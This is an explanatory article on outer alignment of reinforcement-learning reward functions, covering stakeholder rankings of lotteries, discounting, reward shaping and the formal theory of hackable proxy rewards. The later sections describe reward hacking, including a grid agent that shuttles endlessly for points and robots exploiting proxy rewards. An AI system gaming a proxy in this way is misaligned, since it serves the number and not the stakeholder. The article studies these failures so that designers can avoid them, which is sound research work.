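# Outer alignment of reward functions

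## Rewards, returns and the person who sets the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to act so that its numerical rewards add up to a high total. Someone has to write the rule that assigns those rewards, which is called the reward function. It is easy to confuse the question of whether the program was given the right problem with the question of whether it found a good solution.

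Outer alignment concerns the problem. A reward function is outer aligned when it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same order as the person whose task it is. It has this property or lacks it whatever behaviour a training run goes on to produce. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on the design of reward functions, draws the line in the same place. (Inner alignment, a separate matter, asks whether anyone can reliably aim an optimiser at any objective at all, as the Alignment Forum's entry on *Outer Alignment* puts it.)

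The sort of task people would like to hand over is hard to specify correctly. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) worked on lockdown rules for a pandemic, insulin doses for people with diabetes, and driving on a highway. If each patient in critical condition subtracts one point, it isn't obvious how many points a week of strict lockdown should subtract. A much smaller task, where the right number is easy to find, is enough to show how the parts of the problem fit together.

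### States, actions and rewards

In a simple example, a system starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is the top-right cell. Researchers call the system the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state.

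In the grid, the state is the cell the system occupies, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. A move that would take the system off the edge leaves it where it is, as in a grid example in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Every step earns a reward of −1 until the system reaches the goal, where the run ends. Knox uses the same reward in his own grid.

The textbook's theory requires only that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. This is the Markov property, and it gives its name to the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. The grid has this property because the effect of the next move depends on the current cell and not on anything earlier. Real tasks need richer states. For a robot arm, Knox lists joint positions, joint velocities and a camera image of the work area as the state, and an acceleration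 at each joint as the action.

In its full form, a reward function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns one number. In the grid, the reward is −1 for every move from a cell other than the goal. By convention, the reward counts as coming from outside the agent, even when a chip inside the robot calculates it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the reward defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change the reward at will.

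### From rewards to returns

A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions in one run. In one trajectory on the grid, the system goes right, right, up, up, and arrives after four steps. In another, it bumps into the left-hand edge, then goes up, right, down, right, up, up, and arrives after seven.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The short path has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 and the long one has a return of −7, so the short path ranks higher. Economists would call the return utility, and control engineers work with its negative, which they call cost.

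Many tasks add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. For a trajectory τ of N steps with rewards r₁ to r_N, the return is

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} r_N = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}$$

The discounted return equals the plain sum of rewards when γ = 1 and only the next reward when γ = 0. At γ = 0.9, the short path in the grid has a return of about −3.44 and the long path about −5.22. The short path still has the higher return, but the number of steps can no longer be read directly from the return.

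Discounting makes it possible to compare returns on tasks that have no natural end. Without it, a system that received +1 at every step forever would have an infinite return, and so would one that received +2. With γ = 0.9, the two returns are 10 and 20. But discounting also gives distant rewards less weight, and the weight falls faster than people tend to expect. Knox calculates this for self-driving software that acts ten times a second. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its weight, and one 69 seconds ahead keeps a thousandth.

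The discount factor in the problem statement helps determine which behaviour counts as best. Learning algorithms often have a separate discount factor that makes training more stable, and changing it does not change the problem. Below, "discount factor" always means the one in the problem. For tasks that end, such as the grid, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the problem, so γ is 1 from here on unless stated otherwise.

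### Policies and expected return

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. "Go right until you hit the edge, then go up" is a policy for the grid, and so is "pick a direction at random".

The same policy can produce different trajectories, and so different returns, on different runs. The policy itself may involve chance, as the random one does, or the environment may. For example, a robot's wheels may slip, or a patient's blood sugar may respond differently from one day to the next. A policy's expected return is the average of the returns it could produce, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a system reaches the goal in four steps on half its runs and in seven on the other half. Its expected return is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−7) = −5.5.

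The mean time to the goal in that example is 5.5 steps, and this is no coincidence. Without discounting, a run of N steps has a return of exactly −N. Averaging both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = -\mathbb{E}[N]$$

so the policy with the highest expected return is the policy with the lowest mean time to the goal. A policy that wanders for ever collects −1 without end and ranks below every policy whose mean time is finite. If the person who set the task wanted the system to reach the goal in the least time on average, this reward function poses exactly that task. The argument used no training run and no learning algorithm, only the rewards and a line of algebra.

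Some other reward functions are just as easy to interpret. If the reward is 1 for winning a board game and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning, ignoring draws. If the reward in golf is −1 for each stroke, the expected return is minus the mean number of strokes.

The discount factor is as much a part of the problem as the rewards are, as a second comparison in the grid shows. A steady system always takes six steps. An erratic one takes four steps on nine runs out of ten and 26 on the tenth. The erratic system's mean time is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 26 = 6.2 steps, so without discounting the steady system ranks higher, at −6 against −6.2. With γ at 0.9 and every reward still −1, the erratic system ranks higher, with an expected return of about −4.03 against −4.69, because discounting gives the last steps of a very long trip very little weight. The reward function is the same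 in both cases, but with discounting the task is no longer to minimise mean time.

### Who holds the preferences

It helps to distinguish between the person a task is for, the person who writes the reward function, and the program that learns from it.

The stakeholder is the person whose preferences the task is meant to serve. With insulin dosing, this might be the patient, who has a view on how much worse a dangerous low in blood sugar is than a day of slightly high readings. The designer is whoever turns such views into numbers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe how this work is usually divided. An expert in the field knows the task but typically lacks the training to write a reward function, so they offer preferences, constraints or a description of the results they want. A specialist in reinforcement learning then has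 to write or pick a function that fits what the expert provided.

One person can fill both roles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on which goals rewards can express, describes, for example, a designer who has a goal in mind and a separate learning agent that is meant to pursue it. When two people fill the roles, the stakeholder's preferences are the ones that count. An engineer might perfectly capture her own idea of good blood-sugar control and still write the wrong reward function for the patient.

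The learning algorithm is given a problem it cannot change, made up of the environment, the reward function and the discount factor, and it produces a policy, the trained solution. The stakeholder's wishes affect training only through the numbers the designer chose. If the designer leaves out something the stakeholder cares about, more training will not correct the omission.

Two algorithms can work on the same problem and end up with very different policies. One might find the four-step path through the grid within minutes while the other is still hitting walls after a day. The problem's outer alignment is the same in both cases, because once the distribution of starting states is fixed, a reward function and a discount factor rank every possible policy by expected return, including policies that no algorithm will ever find. Knox describes this as a change in perspective, in which "Learning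 is not a consideration." Most people in the field instead think about reward from the algorithm's side, as something to estimate from experience and then increase.

### Outcomes and lotteries

Stakeholders rarely care about every move in a trajectory. There are six four-step paths from the bottom-left corner of the grid to the top-right, and someone who only wants to get there quickly has no reason to favour one over another. A trajectory's outcome consists of the features the stakeholder does care about. In the grid, the outcome is the arrival time, which is the same for all six paths. The reward of −1 per step gives them all the same return, −4, as it should.

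To work out which features belong in the outcome of a real task, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing everything one wants from the task and asking why each item matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because of time, while avoiding tolls matters because of money. The designer then looks for a way to measure each underlying concern. Trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars are straightforward measures. For collisions, Shi and Knox propose peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This is a less direct measure, since braking hard to avoid hitting a child also produces a high reading.

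When an outcome has more than one feature, the reward function sets a rate of exchange between them. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an office robot collects empty drink cans, earning +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Without discounting, a shift with four cans and one rescue has a return of 1, the same as a shift with one can and no rescue. Whoever chose these numbers decided that one rescue cancels out three cans, but the office staff who rescue the robot may weigh a rescue differently.

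A policy seldom guarantees an outcome, so choosing a policy usually means choosing a lottery, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing is a lottery, and so is a certain arrival, which has a single outcome with probability 1. Muslimani and colleagues use the term trajectory distribution for the same idea applied to whole trajectories, before they are reduced to the features that matter. In both cases, the expected return determines the lottery's rank.

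A stakeholder's ranking of certain outcomes does not determine how they rank lotteries. In the earlier example, the steady system always takes six steps, and the erratic one takes four steps nine times in ten and 26 otherwise. A stakeholder who always prefers to arrive sooner, but has a train to catch at the fifth step, ranks any two certain arrival times the same way as the undiscounted −1-per-step reward function. Yet the reward function ranks the steady system higher because its mean time is lower. The stakeholder may well choose the erratic one, because they would catch the train nine times out of ten with it and never with the steady system.

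## When a reward function ranks outcomes as the stakeholder does

The traveller with a train to catch and the −1-per-step reward function rank every pair of certain arrival times the same way, and their rankings differ only over a gamble. In his lecture, Knox proposes that a perfectly aligned reward function ranks distributions over outcomes as the human stakeholder does. By this definition, the −1-per-step reward function is misaligned for this traveller.

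### The definition

The definition compares two rankings. One belongs to the stakeholder. Knox assumes that people have such a ranking, which is open to doubt. The other follows by arithmetic from the reward function and the discount factor, and Muslimani and colleagues write out the rule. Take two probability distributions over trajectories, η_A and η_B (η is the Greek letter eta). Then

$$\eta_A \succsim_{(r,\gamma)} \eta_B \iff \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta_A}[G(\tau)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \eta_B}[G(\tau)]$$

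Under reward function r and discount factor γ, distribution A ranks at least as high as distribution B exactly when A's expected return is at least as high as B's, so distributions with equal expected returns tie. The rule also applies to a single trajectory that is certain to occur.

Now write ≽ with a subscript h for the human's ranking. The reward function and discount factor are perfectly aligned when, for every pair of distributions,

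$$\eta_A \succsim_{h} \eta_B \iff \eta_A \succsim_{(r,\gamma)} \eta_B$$

A reward function fails this standard if it puts even one pair of options in the wrong order. It also fails if it gives two options different expected returns when the stakeholder is indifferent between them, or equal expected returns when the stakeholder prefers one. The size of the difference doesn't matter until chance is involved. For example, returns of 10 and 0 put two options in the same order as returns of 0.1 and 0.

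Muslimani and colleagues compare only distributions with the same mix of starting states. A drive that begins in a snowstorm will usually go worse than one that begins in sunshine, whoever is driving. Since the system doesn't choose its starting state, no decision depends on how those two drives compare.

### A safe drive, a parked car and a crash

Knox illustrates the definition with a self-driving car. Muslimani and colleagues use the same example, which they credit to a 2024 workshop paper by Knox and MacGlashan, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*. The car can drive safely to its destination (a return of 10), stay parked (0), or crash (−50). Nearly everyone would rank arriving best, staying parked next, and crashing worst.

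The trouble starts with a fourth option, a lottery with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 9 - 5 = 4$$

Since 4 is more than 0, the lottery ranks above staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues expect a human stakeholder to prefer staying parked. At one crash in ten drives, somebody who drove to work and back five days a week would crash about once a week.

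| Option | Expected return | Rank by expected return | Rank for this stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe drive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

To repair the ranking, the designer can make the crash worse. If the other two returns stay where they are and a crash has return c, the lottery falls below staying parked when

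$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times c < 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c < -90$$

At exactly −90 the two options tie. So a crash return of −91 puts all four options in the stakeholder's order.

It does so only for this lottery, though. A stakeholder who would rather stay parked than accept a 1% chance of crashing needs a crash return below −990, and one who refuses a chance of one in a thousand needs it below −9,990. As the acceptable risk shrinks, the required penalty grows roughly in proportion. A designer who picks −50 because it seems suitably bad has therefore also decided how much danger a trip is worth. In this case, driving ranks above staying parked at any crash risk below one in six. (Finding this break-even risk is also a way to test a reward function.)

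Only the relative sizes of the three returns matter here, so the return for a crash has no meaning without the other two. If the designer multiplied all three by a hundred, a crash would return −5,000 and the break-even risk would still be one in six. But cutting the return for a safe drive from 10 to 5 would move the 90/10 lottery below staying parked, since 4.5 − 5 is negative.

### Why certain outcomes are not enough

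If the designer had checked only the three certain outcomes, any negative return for a crash would have passed, including −1. With a return of −1, a car that crashes on nine drives out of ten and arrives on the tenth has an expected return of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. The reward function would rank this car above a parked one, even though it puts the certain outcomes in the right order.

Even if nobody would choose −1 for a crash, the bad outcome in a real task may be less familiar and the right penalty less obvious, and the same check would miss the same kind of error. Designers also have to consider lotteries from the start, because no car on a public road is certain to arrive safely.

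Some work on reward design nonetheless defines alignment by certain trajectories alone. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a data set in which a person has compared pairs of trajectories, and calls a reward function human-aligned if the preferred trajectory in every pair has the higher return. If the data set consisted of the safe drive, the parked car and the crash, then crash returns of −1, −50 and −1,000,000 would all qualify. The paper also proposes a method for learning reward functions from such comparisons. It proves that, in the idealised case of error-free answers and at a theoretical limit of the method, the best solutions are exactly the human-aligned reward functions. Even then, the method would not distinguish between crash returns of −1 and −1,000,000 on those data.

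Richer comparisons between trajectories with certain outcomes can narrow the sizes down. Shi and Knox, who also define alignment by a ranking of trajectories, assume that the return is a weighted sum of a few measured features. They find the weights by asking which of two invented trajectories the stakeholder prefers, choosing each pair to halve the remaining range of weights. Suppose a passenger prefers a 30-minute trip for \$10 to a 40-minute trip for \$6. Saving ten minutes is then worth more than \$4 to her. If she switches to the 40-minute trip when the 30-minute trip costs \$16, saving ten minutes is worth less than \$10. Her two answers show that she values a minute at between 40 cents and \$1.

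Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of time and money fixes the passenger's attitude to risk without asking her about it, so the designer still needs to ask about lotteries. Suppose two passengers both value a minute at a dollar, so that each trip has a total cost in time and fares. One wants the lowest average cost. The other dreads bad trips and wants the lowest average squared cost. They give identical answers about every pair of trips whose costs are certain, because a lower cost also has a lower square. Suppose they then choose between a trip that always costs 60 and one that costs 10 half the time and 100 the other half. The first passenger takes the gamble because its average cost is lower, 55 against 60. The second refuses it because its average squared cost is higher, 5,050 against 3,600. A weighted sum of time and money fits only the first passenger, and questions about trips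 whose costs are certain can't reveal which passenger the designer is talking to.

A comparison may involve chance even when it seems not to. A designer might show a stakeholder two short video clips, one of a car waiting at a junction and one of a car pulling out into traffic. Neither clip shows how the drive ends, so the stakeholder has to guess. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) formalizes this by treating each fragment as a lottery over the ways it could play out, so that a person prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer its lottery. On this account, the ranking of fragments depends on the rewards collected so far plus the value the person expects from the rest. A stakeholder who dislikes the clip of the car pulling out may object to crashes, or may just think the car's brakes are poor. Comparing complete trajectories, and lotteries with stated probabilities,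 removes this guesswork.

### Outcomes rather than every detail

Knox applies the stakeholder's ranking to outcomes because no passenger has an opinion about each of the 3,000 decisions a car makes in five minutes at ten per second. Muslimani and colleagues state their rule for whole trajectories. The two versions agree as long as the stakeholder considers trajectories with the same outcome equally good, in which case the reward function must give those trajectories equal returns.

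Knox's lecture includes a published reward function that would fail this condition for many passengers. It comes from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues on automated driving, and it adds up four terms:

- a reward that rises with speed, from 0 at 40 km/h to 1 at 80 km/h
- −10 for a collision
- +0.5 for overtaking another vehicle
- −0.25 for changing lane

Suppose two cars safely cover the same distance in the same time, but one stays in its lane while the other changes lane once and overtakes three vehicles. Without discounting, the speed terms add up to the same total for both, but the second car earns an extra 3 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 points. A passenger who only wants to arrive safely and on time would value the two drives equally. Rewarding overtaking is also harmful because those points can offset penalties elsewhere in the sum, with twenty overtakes canceling out a collision.

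For a passenger who gets carsick, lane changes do belong in the outcome. Shi and Knox list passenger discomfort among the basic concerns of a car journey and suggest measuring it with a satisfaction score. So which features belong in the outcome depends on the stakeholder. Knox advises starting with the simplest set of features that separates degrees of success and failure. This keeps the number of outcomes small enough for a person to rank, but it may omit a feature that turns out to matter.

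### Distributions rather than policies

Muslimani and colleagues define the ranking over distributions rather than policies because the policies that reinforcement learning usually considers can't produce every distribution. Ranking policies directly may seem more natural, since the point of a reward function is to find a good policy, and expected return does rank them once the mix of starting states is fixed.

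On the three-by-three grid, one route to the goal goes right, up, right, up, and another goes up, right, up, right. Both pass through the centre cell. Suppose a system takes each route on half its runs. At the centre, it must go right if it arrived from below and up if it arrived from the left. A standard policy chooses based only on the current cell, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. If it sometimes goes right at the centre and sometimes up, it will also produce routes that mix the two halves. A system that remembers its first move could produce the original distribution. The stakeholder can rank that distribution like any other, and it would be odd for the meaning of alignment to depend on how much memory the system has.

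In the formal definition, the distributions don't have to be possible under the environment's physics. This lets a designer ask simple questions about a complicated task. For example, the designer can ask about an exact 90/10 lottery between a safe drive and a crash without finding a car that behaves that way. The same freedom also makes the standard stricter than any one environment requires, because a reward function counts as misaligned if it misranks two lotteries that no policy could produce.

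### Why the discount factor belongs to the definition

The ranking carries two subscripts, r and γ, because a change of discount factor can reorder the options, as it did with the steady and erratic systems in the grid. Knox has an example that involves no chance, with two loops that begin and end at the same state. Each takes two steps. The left loop pays 1 on its first step and 0 on its second, while the right loop pays 0 and then 2. A system that goes round one loop for ever has a return of

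$$G_{\text{left}} = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad G_{\text{right}} = 2\gamma + 2\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The right loop has the higher return when 2γ > 1, that is, when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.4, the left loop returns about 1.19 and the right about 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the left returns about 5.3 and the right about 9.5. Suppose the rewards count parcels and the stakeholder wants as many delivered as possible over the long run. The right loop delivers twice as many, but when γ is below 0.5 the optimal policy takes the left loop, even though every reward is an accurate count.

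Few designers would set γ as low as 0.5, but values much closer to 1 can cause similar trouble when a system acts many times a second. Knox's figures for self-driving software with γ = 0.99 belong to a larger set. With one action every 100 milliseconds, a reward falls to a tenth of its weight after 0.1 × log 0.1 / log γ seconds, and each further tenfold drop takes as long again:

| Discount factor | 10% of weight left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
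|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.19 s | 4.37 s | 6.56 s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 s | 45.8 s | 68.7 s |
| 0.999 | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

Discounting can undo a repair to the crash penalty. Suppose the designer lowers the crash return from −50 to −100. Without discounting, the 90/10 lottery is then worth 9 − 10 = −1 and correctly ranks below staying parked. Now suppose a safe drive takes 30 seconds, while on the bad runs the car takes a wrong turning and crashes after 60. With γ = 0.99 per step, ten steps per second, and the full reward or penalty arriving at the end of the run, the safe arrival keeps about 5% of its weight and the crash about 0.24%. The lottery's expected return rises to about 0.42, so it ranks above staying parked again, even though the rewards are the same.

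The figures in the table also depend on the length of a step. If engineers upgrade the car's software to act 20 times a second and leave γ at 0.99, a reward falls to a tenth of its weight in about 11.5 seconds instead of 22.9. This changes the task, perhaps without the engineers noticing. To keep the task the same, they would have to increase γ to √0.99, or about 0.995.

Knox suspects that this kind of discounting tends to make alignment worse, because people don't evaluate outcomes that way. But some stakeholders surely do. An investor who compares payments at a fixed interest rate discounts exponentially, so a discount factor below 1 could be part of an accurate specification for her. In either case, the stakeholder's preferences have to determine the discount factor. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also takes this approach, giving an algorithm that builds a reward function from preferences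 that satisfy certain axioms. The algorithm sorts the outcomes, finds an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes for each of the others, and calculates both the rewards and the discount factor from the results.

### The missing learning algorithm

The definition does not mention the learning algorithm or the discount factor it uses internally. If the reward for a crash is −50, the problem is misaligned for a passenger who would rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of crashing. If training goes badly and the car never learns to leave its parking space, this passenger will be safe, but the reward function will still rank the dangerous drive above staying parked.

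## A full match, the right best behaviour, and a near match

A designer might reasonably settle for less than a match on every lottery over outcomes. She might ask only that the reward function rank the policies available in this environment as the stakeholder does, or only that the policies with the highest expected return be the ones the stakeholder likes best.

A reward function that ranks all lotteries correctly also ranks all policies correctly, and one that ranks all policies correctly has the right policies at the top. Neither implication holds in reverse. The differences between the three standards are easiest to see by changing a reward function slightly and checking which standards it still meets.

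### Changes that preserve the ranking

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every expected return by that number, so no two options swap places.

Adding rewards is riskier. Designers often pay a system for progress so that it doesn't have to find the goal by blind luck, a practice known as reward shaping. Most payments of this sort change the task, but in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form that does not. The designer picks a function Φ (the Greek letter phi), called the potential, that gives a number to each state, and replaces the reward r with

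$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state the system leaves, a is its action and s′ is the state it reaches. Over the first three steps of a trajectory, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the run continues for ever and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks to nothing, which leaves

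$$\mathbb{E}[G'] = \mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

Shaping therefore lowers the expected return of every trajectory distribution by the average potential of its starting states. Two distributions with the same mix of starting states lose the same amount, so they keep their order. Muslimani and colleagues prove this and also prove that if the mixes differ, some potential reverses the order.

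On the three-by-three grid, a direct trip to the goal takes four steps from the corner and two from the centre, so a reward of −1 per step gives returns of −4 and −2. Suppose the potential of a cell is minus twice its distance from the goal, or −8 at the corner and −4 at the centre. The shaped returns are then −4 + 8 = 4 and −2 + 4 = 2, so the longer trip now ranks higher. As with the drives in snow and sunshine, no decision depends on this comparison.

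When a run ends, the potential of its final state stays in the sum. This causes no trouble on the grid, because every completed run ends at the goal, where the potential is zero. If a run could end either at the goal or in a crash, giving those two states different potentials would change the task. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run can end avoids the problem.

Adding the same constant to every reward often changes which policies are best. Without discounting, a constant k adds kN to the return of a run of N steps, so longer runs gain more when k is positive. According to Knox, all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length for the best policies to stay the same. Tasks that never end or that have a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks that stop at a goal or a failure usually don't. If we add 1 to every reward on the grid, each move earns 0, so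 all routes tie. If we add 2, each move earns +1, so a system gets the highest return by never reaching the goal.

How many other harmless changes are there? Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on measuring differences between reward functions, use a theorem that gives a complete list for tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when one can turn the first into the second by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and a change known as S′-redistribution. (In that setting, adding a constant is just shaping with the same potential everywhere.)

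S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average for that action the same. Suppose a delivery robot's wheels slip on one move in ten, and each slip leaves the robot where it was. One reward function subtracts 1 point for every attempted move. Another subtracts 10 points for a slip and nothing for a successful move. Both subtract an average of 1 point per attempt, so they give every policy the same expected return.

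The flat charge and the slip charge rank some trajectories differently. A trajectory with twelve attempts and no slips returns −12 under the flat charge and 0 under the slip charge. One with five attempts and one slip returns −5 under the flat charge and −10 under the slip charge. A stakeholder who wants quick deliveries ranks the five-attempt trajectory higher, as does the flat charge, but the slip charge ranks it lower. The slip charge is therefore not a full match, even though it ranks every policy correctly.

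That shortfall starts to matter when the building changes. If somebody lays carpet in one corridor and the wheels never slip there, the slip charge doesn't penalise a detour over the carpet, however long, while the flat charge still applies to every move. A reward function that ranks lotteries correctly, including those that can't arise in the current environment, still ranks policies correctly when the environment changes.

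### The right path and the wrong order

In the grid example from Knox's lecture, the stakeholder wants the system to reach the goal in the least time on average. One reward function in the lecture ranks the best policies correctly but puts the rest in the wrong order. It gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other move. A direct trip returns 0, the highest possible return, so the best path is the same as under a reward of −1 per step.

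The reward can rank a slower trip above a faster one. Suppose the system bumps into a wall three times and then goes straight to the goal. It wastes three steps and has a return of −3. If it instead goes right, left, right, left and then straight to the goal, it wastes four steps but has a return of −2. Each of the two steps to the left loses a point, but the steps that retrace them lose none because they count as progress.

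| Trip | Steps taken | Return at −1 per step | Return at 0 towards the goal, −1 otherwise | Return at 0 towards, −1 for a bump, −2 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three bumps | 7 | −7 | −3 | −3 |
| Two steps away | 8 | −8 | −2 | −4 |

The last column shows the corrected reward. A step away from the goal wastes two steps, so its reward should be −2. Knox's misaligned version differs from this harmless one by one point, and only on steps away from the goal. Potential-based shaping produces the corrected numbers from the −1-per-step reward if the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and every return in the column is exactly 4 higher than the return at −1 per step.

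Another reward function in the lecture gives 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 otherwise. It is the misaligned version with 1 added to every reward, and this change means that going directly to the goal is no longer the best behaviour. A direct trip now returns 4, while a system that shuttles between two cells can earn 1 every second step indefinitely.

Knox also asks what would happen if somebody moved the goal, or if the designer had misjudged which moves lead to it. If there were a wall across the grid, the quickest route might begin with a step away from the goal. A designer who rewards steps "towards the goal" has to work out the solution herself, and her mistakes become part of the task. She doesn't need to know the solution to use the −1-per-step reward.

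### Why the order below the best matters

Training often stops before it reaches the best policy. Suppose an engineer has time for two short training runs. One produces the system that bumps into walls, and the other produces the system that doubles back. If she keeps the system with the higher return, she keeps the slower one. The same error can occur within a single run. An update that replaces three bumps with two steps away raises the return from −3 to −2, even though the system now arrives later.

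Muslimani and colleagues make a related point about online learning, where a system does its job while it learns. A delivery robot that needs six months to find the best route uses worse routes until then, and its owner cares about those deliveries too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) adds that training is hard to predict, so designers can't count on reaching the optimum or rule out a sudden jump to a quite different way of scoring well.

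Some definitions of outer alignment require only that the reward function have the right best policies, and this can be reasonable. A computer can solve the three-by-three grid exactly. If the designer knows she will deploy the exact solution, how the reward function ranks the clumsy trips has no practical consequence.

The weaker standard is also much easier to meet. Skalse, Howe and colleagues examine an environment with two states and two actions, which allows four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and reward functions can produce only 12 of them. But a reward function can put any one of the four on top by giving 1 to the action that policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action.

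The weaker standard spares the stakeholder fewer difficult questions than it may seem to. Even to describe only the behaviour she wants from a car, she has to decide how much crash risk a quicker trip is worth, because the best route depends on it. For most tasks outside a textbook, nobody can verify that training has found the best policy, so it is worth making sure that the reward function also ranks the other policies correctly.

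### Reward functions that never pull apart

The reward function a designer can write usually only approximates what the stakeholder wants. Researchers call it a proxy, and call the reward function that would express the stakeholder's wishes the true reward function. Designers might hope that a simpler proxy could omit some of the true reward function's distinctions without reversing any. Skalse and colleagues work out when that is possible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

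Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward function are unhackable if the proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward function. The proxy can still rank two policies equal when the true reward function ranks one higher. A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same expected return. Two reward functions are equivalent on the set if they rank its policies identically.

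The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot picks which rooms to clean, with no element of chance, this pair of reward functions is unhackable, because the proxy treats some outcomes as equal when the owner doesn't but never reverses the owner's ranking. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

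Leaving one room out of the proxy is therefore safe only if the robot's choices can't involve chance. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. Its expected return is 0.5 under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen and 1.5 under the true reward function. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 under both. So the proxy ranks the attic-only robot higher, even though that robot cleans fewer rooms on average.

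The main theorem shows that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every policy with slightly different action probabilities is in it too. So if a system can adjust its probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, a proxy either ranks all its policies exactly as the true reward function does, ranks them all equal, or reverses the order of some pair.

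The proof is short when a system may toss a weighted coin at the start of a run and remember the result. If no reversal exists between two non-trivial reward functions, they share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose the system follows the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the expected return under each reward function rises steadily from its lowest value to its highest, so any other policy ties with this mixture at some value of λ under each. If those values were 0.4 under the first reward function and 0.6 under the second, the mixture at 0.5 would rank above the policy under the first and below it under the second, which is a reversal. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both reward functions rank policies by the same value of λ.

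Standard policies choose afresh at every step and can't store the result of a coin toss, so they need a different argument. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives one based on small adjustments. If a small change to a policy's action probabilities raises one expected return and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two expected returns rise and fall together everywhere, and the rankings are the same.

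Considering only good policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also covers the set of policies whose expected return is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Both sets still leave room for small adjustments.

A finite set of policies can have an unhackable proxy. If one gradually alters a reward function until two policies swap places, they tie at some point along the way, and the altered function then no longer distinguishes them but hasn't reversed any ranking. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to prove that every finite set with at least some variety has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects what counts as enough variety. It depends on how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later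 steps discounted. If the policies, plotted by these frequencies, all lie on a single line, a non-trivial reward function can only rank them in one direction along the line or the other, so any non-trivial proxy either matches the original ranking or reverses it.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large enough to matter. The difference might be a thousandth of a point, between two policies that no training run would visit. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true expected returns differ by more than some tolerance. The definition also treats both directions of error alike. As they acknowledge, a dishwashing robot whose proxy fails to reward solving climate change counts as having a hackable reward function, though nobody would call that omission a defect.

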